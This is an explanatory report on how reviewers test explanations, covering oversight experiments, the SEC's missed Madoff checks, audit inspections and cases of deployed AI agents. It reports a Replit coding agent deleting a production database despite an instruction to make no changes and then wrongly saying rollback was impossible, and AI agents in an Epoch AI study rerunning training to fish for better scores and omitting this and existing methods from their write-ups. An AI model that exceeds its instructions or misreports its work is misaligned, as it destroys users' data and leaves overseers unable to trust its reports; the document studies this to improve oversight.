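The shop's reviewer could list four possible causes: a campaign, a faulty batch of kettles, duplicate payments, and customers who had learned how to get any claim approved. Ruling them out is harder without records. Warehouse staff could rule out the kettles by counting returns, but they can't rule out duplicate payments, and neither can the reviewer from general knowledge. The reviewer should therefore use the second stage to decide which record to ask for, and should leave a cause on the list if nobody can test it.

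#### A deliberative mindset

In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) tried a less specific intervention, putting auditors into a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh considerations before settling on a course of action. These auditors were better at identifying unreasonable estimates because they noticed and used contradictory information from different parts of the audit. A summary by Professional Judgment Matters (2015) reports that they improved by thinking differently rather than by working harder.

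The benefit may not be reliable. In *A Study of Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, a later thesis, participants with a deliberative mindset noticed more incidental information, answering questions about it correctly more often. But no mindset made participants less likely to judge complex estimates reasonable.

Identifying more unreasonable estimates reduces false acceptances, but a fair test would also include reasonable estimates that look odd. The intervention also depends on what is in the file, which may contain no contradictions if the agent wrote all of it.

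### The procedures compared

The table compares each procedure with the same task done without it. Bo's figures cover only people whose first answer differed from the advice. The false rejections for forcing steps come from the calculation above. The last column is mostly inferred, because few of these experiments withheld the evidence from people who would normally need it.

| Procedure | Participants | False acceptances | False rejections | Time or effort | Without access to the evidence |
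|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or requesting advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 online workers | 64% to 48% | About 28% to 33% | 30 seconds for waiting | Weak, because a first answer is mostly a guess |
| Questions about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | 214 online workers | No clear change | No clear change | Extra questions, but no clear rise in reported workload | Can identify what to check, but not check it |
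| A route that is easy to check (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | 731 online workers in five experiments | Fell in large mazes | Not reported separately | Less effort to check | No |
| Passages instead of an explanation (Si and colleagues) | 80 online workers in five groups | 65% to 46% | 13% to 21% | 1.5 minutes more per claim | No |
| Arguments for and against instead of one explanation (Si and colleagues) | Same experiment | 65% to 44% | 13% to 27% | Two texts to read | Yes, if the writer of the arguments has access |
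| Links added to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 308 online workers | 83% to 77% | 22% to 20% | 13 to 23 seconds more | No, unless the reviewer can open independent sources |
| Contradictions in an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Same experiment | 83% to 70% | Not tested | No clear change | Yes, but it misses consistent false stories |
| Reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues) | 400 online workers in four groups | 56% to 44% | 34% to 29% | Little | Doubtful, because there is nothing to verify against |
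| Highlighted uncertainty (Bo and colleagues) | Same experiment | 56% to 38% | 34% to 48% | Somewhat more | Yes, but mainly as general caution |
| Reasoning with the answer removed (Bo and colleagues) | Same experiment | 56% to 37% | 34% to 42% | Much more | Yes, but mainly as general caution |
| Deliberative mindset (Griffith and colleagues) | Auditors | Fell | Not established | A short exercise | Only if the file contains contradictory information |

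## Inspection reports, failures and deployed AI agents

Participants in most of these experiments risked no more than a few dollars by accepting a false explanation, and researchers had written or chosen the explanations. In records of real reviews, reviewers have much more at stake and explainers have their own reasons for what they say. These reviewers could often have called a third party to check, which someone judging a written case can't do.

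However, these records have two large gaps. They include an accepted falsehood only if someone later discovers it. If reviewers accept 1,000 false explanations and 50 are discovered, an investigator can study only those 50, which may be the clumsiest lies or the ones that cost the most. The records also lack a comparison group. An inquiry might find that reviewers had accepted an unchecked explanation before nine out of ten scandals, but this means little if they also accept unchecked explanations from nine out of ten honest firms.

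### The Madoff examinations

In December 2008, the New York stockbroker Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. His clients thought he was buying shares in large American companies and using options (contracts that can limit losses) to keep their returns steady. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had conducted three examinations and two investigations related to this business without discovering the fraud.

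In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. One, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. SEC staff also knew of two magazine articles from 2001 that questioned Madoff's unusually consistent returns.

The table shows four of the anomalies and what became of them. Most of it comes from the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), which covers a 2004 examination run from Washington and a 2005 examination run from New York. The "gut feel" explanation comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*.

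| What looked wrong | Madoff's explanation | What SEC staff did | Who could have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He claimed to trade more options than the market seemed able to supply | He had stopped using options for this strategy after January 2004 | Dropped the question, although the complaint and the articles contradicted him | The clearing house for options, or his clients |
| Nobody could see where his trades took place | Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London | Asked Barclays, which reported no recent activity, but never contacted the British affiliate it mentioned | The affiliate |
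| His returns hardly varied for years | He had a perfect "gut feel" for the market | Took him at his word | The depository that recorded his firm's shares |
| He kept changing the number of his advisory clients | None, then four, then "closer to 15" | Wrote down the changes but called none of the clients | The clients |

According to Kotz, the examiners caught Madoff in contradictions but either disregarded them or asked him to explain them, and accepted his answers even when they seemed implausible. The auditors who recognized contradictory evidence but failed to use it had a similar difficulty.

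#### The check that would have settled it

The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps records of the shares that brokers hold. The consultants who prepared the inspector general's review obtained DTC's figures for January 26, 2005. Madoff's paperwork for that day showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies for a single client fund. DTC's records showed that his whole firm held 90,200, about one share for every 400 he claimed.

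The consultants found the same problem in trading volumes. Statements for another client's two funds showed trades of 1,643,600 Oracle shares on March 14, 2005, but Madoff's firm had reported only about 136,850 to the stock exchange's system. For every stock and day the consultants tested, this client's supposed trades exceeded the firm's total reported trades.

An honest broker holding these shares for clients would have passed the DTC check, so it should cause few false rejections. But the examiners would have needed to choose the date carefully. On some days, Madoff's paperwork showed the fund entirely in US Treasury bills. A broker can also hold those through foreign institutions, so the records for those days would have been much less conclusive. The consultants also did not have enough data to verify his options trading.

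Even without DTC's records, the examiners could have asked whether Madoff's story about Europe was a sufficient explanation. To trade there before the American markets opened, he would have had to buy or sell several hundred thousand shares of each company every day, at hours when few people traded American shares. The consultants considered this unlikely.

#### Why nobody made the check

Unlike Madoff's clients and their auditors, the SEC had the legal power to get these records. The Washington team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers, the industry's own regulator, for trading data, but never sent it. They said reviewing the data would have taken too long. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), its chairman, Christopher Dodd, complained that staff had accepted claims they could have verified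 with one phone call or letter.

In 1992, SEC staff looked at DTC records, but they got them from Madoff instead of from DTC. This is the same mistake as comparing the refund agent's ledger with the agent's own forecast. Later, Madoff gave examiners his DTC account number and expected them to call on Monday morning. "I thought it was the end game, over," he told Kotz, as Talking Points Memo reported, but the examiners did not follow up with DTC.

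In a later investigation, Enforcement staff asked the dealers' association whether Madoff held any options on a certain date. The association reported that he held none, but the staff took no further action. An outside check protects reviewers only if they act when it contradicts the explanation they were given.

When the consultants judged the examiners, they already knew that Madoff was guilty, which can make a missed clue look more obvious than it was. But their main finding doesn't depend on hindsight, because they requested the records and ran the comparison themselves. We can't tell from this case how often SEC examiners accepted equally weak explanations from honest brokers.

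Several private firms saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest with Madoff. Their decision was easier in one respect, because an investor who wrongly distrusts a broker only misses an opportunity, while a regulator needs evidence before it can accuse anyone.

The failed examinations also made the fraud more convincing. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this reassured them. A reviewer who closes a case based on the refund agent's explanation may similarly create a record that later reviewers mistake for evidence that someone checked it.

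The SEC's examinations office accepted all 37 of the review's recommendations. One would require staff to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party. Another would stop examiners from relying on a firm's word alone on significant questions, such as whether trades took place and who holds the assets.

### What audit inspectors find

Audit inspectors read the files of completed audits, most of which never become scandals. In October 2025, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published its *Audit Quality Review*, which covers two years of inspections at the twelve largest firms. It includes only "key" findings, each serious enough for the FRC to rate the audit as needing improvement.

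Many of these findings concern explanations that auditors did not test. When a company's factories, brands or other long-term assets may have lost value, its managers estimate what the assets will earn. In this area, 68% of the key findings concerned how auditors had challenged and evaluated the managers' assumptions, such as those about future cash flows. Half the revenue findings concerned long-term contracts, where problems included a lack of external evidence. Another 30% concerned rebates and income received in advance, where some auditors had not compared management's figures with independent evidence.

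These percentages are shares of the findings, not of the audits, so they don't show how often auditors accept explanations without checking them. They may also contain errors, because the FRC used an AI tool to convert the original document into the web version and warns that no human has verified the result.

The FRC also describes good work. In one example, auditors tested revenue partly by comparing it with bank statements and confirming balances with customers who accounted for more than 99% of it. Madoff's examiners had lists of his clients and could have made similar inquiries.

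More recent inspections suggest the problem continues. According to CPIA's summary of the FRC's July 2026 review, the causes of poor audits include late involvement by senior reviewers, too much reliance on the previous year's approach, and biases that weaken skepticism. Outside the six largest firms, fewer than half of the inspected audits of public interest entities, such as listed companies and banks, had a positive outcome.

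In the United States, the PCAOB (2026) reported on its 2025 inspection of PwC, one of the four largest audit firms. The most common deficiencies in the audits themselves involved evaluating the client's accounting methods or disclosures, testing its controls, and testing its estimates. Testing an estimate often means evaluating management's reasons for it, but the estimates category doesn't separate explanations that auditors failed to check from other mistakes.

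In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, describes a continued fall in deficiency rates as a sign of meaningful progress. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes, however, that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required a substantial reduction in staff. Fewer deficiencies could therefore mean better audits, less demanding inspections or both.

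#### Inspectors without the ledgers

Inspectors face some of the same limits as the shop's reviewer. The PCAOB says that its inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company has made public. They cannot directly question the company's managers or examine its books, so when they find a deficiency in an audit, they often can't tell whether the company's accounts are misstated.

A deficiency in an inspection report usually means that the auditor had too little evidence for a conclusion, which may still be correct. An auditor can receive the same criticism for accepting a true explanation without checking it as for accepting a false one. Inspections are therefore useful for finding weak procedures, but they can't measure how often auditors accept false explanations.

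Inspection reports provide even less evidence on AI tools. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reported that the six largest UK audit firms were not formally measuring how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. The FRC's main categories of inspection findings include IT testing but not AI, so they don't show how often auditors accepted a machine's explanation without checking it.

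### The database that could be restored

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a platform where users tell an AI agent what to program. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted his production database, which held live data. The agent acknowledged the deletion and, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, called it "a catastrophic error in judgment".

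Lemkin then needed to know whether he could restore the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state. In posts on X that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and told him it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried it anyway, and posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had recovered the data manually, but Lemkin credited the rollback in his posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and said the company had backups. Lemkin paraphrased the agent's claim about the rollback in his post, so the claim's exact wording is less certain than the outcome.

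Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The outcome fits both explanations, but he didn't need to decide between them because trying the rollback tested the claim directly.

The false claim also made the agent's mistake look worse. People often trust an admission that harms the speaker, and the agent had just made a frank confession. A reviewer who looked only for self-serving excuses would have had no reason to doubt the claim. But believing it could have led Lemkin to stop trying to recover his data, and so to lose it.

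He could also have consulted what appear to be Replit's own instructions, quoted by The Stack, which state that a rollback includes "any database changes". They refer to the user's development environment, so they might not have settled whether live data could be restored, but they gave him a reason to try a rollback. The shop's reviewer could likewise look up how the payment system handles reversals instead of asking the agent whether a duplicate payment is recoverable.

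At least one account repeated the false claim even after the test. California Insider wrote that Lemkin had "no ability to roll back the changes", although its article also included Masad's statement about backups.

Replit responded by separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and working on a planning mode in which the agent can't change live code. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its explanations more accurate. The case became public because something went badly wrong and the user had a large audience, so it can't be used to estimate how often coding agents give false accounts of their errors, or how often users believe them.

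### Write-ups that hid where a result came from

A case from October 2026 is much better documented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents can invent a new training method. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

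Fable 5's method did not improve performance, and Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading of the results. But both write-ups implied success. They described the new methods in detail and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

Some of the reported improvement came from luck. Two nearly identical training runs will produce slightly different scores, so an agent that repeats a run many times and reports the best result can make a useless method look good. Suppose such a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The best of ten runs will average about 53, and someone who reads only that score may credit the method with a 3-point gain.

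#### How the graders could tell

Epoch AI's reviewers had the agents' transcripts as well as their write-ups. The transcripts showed that both models repeated runs despite recognizing that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them.

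The reviewers also made comparisons that the write-ups had left out. Sol's method slowed training considerably, so they compared scores after similar amounts of training time. With that adjustment, and counting only the part of the method that the task's rules allowed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, down from 35%.

In another test, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen during training. Astra never mentioned that its work was based on an existing method, but the reviewers found that it had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, "SDPO".

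According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both, though they said nothing directly untrue. Reviewers would therefore have caught little by looking for contradictions, and might have caught little more by checking each sentence. They needed to know what the agents had tried and left out.

The refund agent could mislead the shop in the same way. Suppose it reports that a new rule for spotting false claims reduced refunds by 3%. If the agent tried 20 rules and reported only the best, some or all of that improvement may be due to chance. The reviewer should get the number of rules tried from a log that the agent can't edit, and test the chosen rule on a new month's claims.

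Owen and Bye are unsure whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. Their evidence comes from a few models on a single research task, with no human write-ups for comparison, and human researchers can overstate results too. The reviewers could detect only misreporting that left some trace. These transcripts contained unusually full disclosures, but other models' reasoning traces have often omitted what influenced an answer, so a transcript with no admission of misreporting would not show that the write-up was complete.

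### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Lawmakers increasingly expect people to catch problems like these. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

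Article 14 of the Act was originally to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone that date to December 2, 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories.

There is little evidence that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it. In the closest test, by Bo and colleagues, an AI's advice came with a reminder to verify it, which helped on one task but not the other. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most students still followed a model that they knew had been wrong four times in a row.

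Auditors have had a similar duty, called professional skepticism, for decades, but inspectors still find that bias weakens it. The examiners who investigated Madoff had complaints suggesting that he was not trading at all, but they accepted his answers.

Warnings about specific flaws may work better than general ones. In the experiment by Glover and colleagues, describing a weak test's flaws beforehand helped audit seniors but not graduate students. This suggests that an overseer needs to know how a particular system fails, which a general warning about automation bias doesn't teach.

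Article 14 is stricter about AI that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, it requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.
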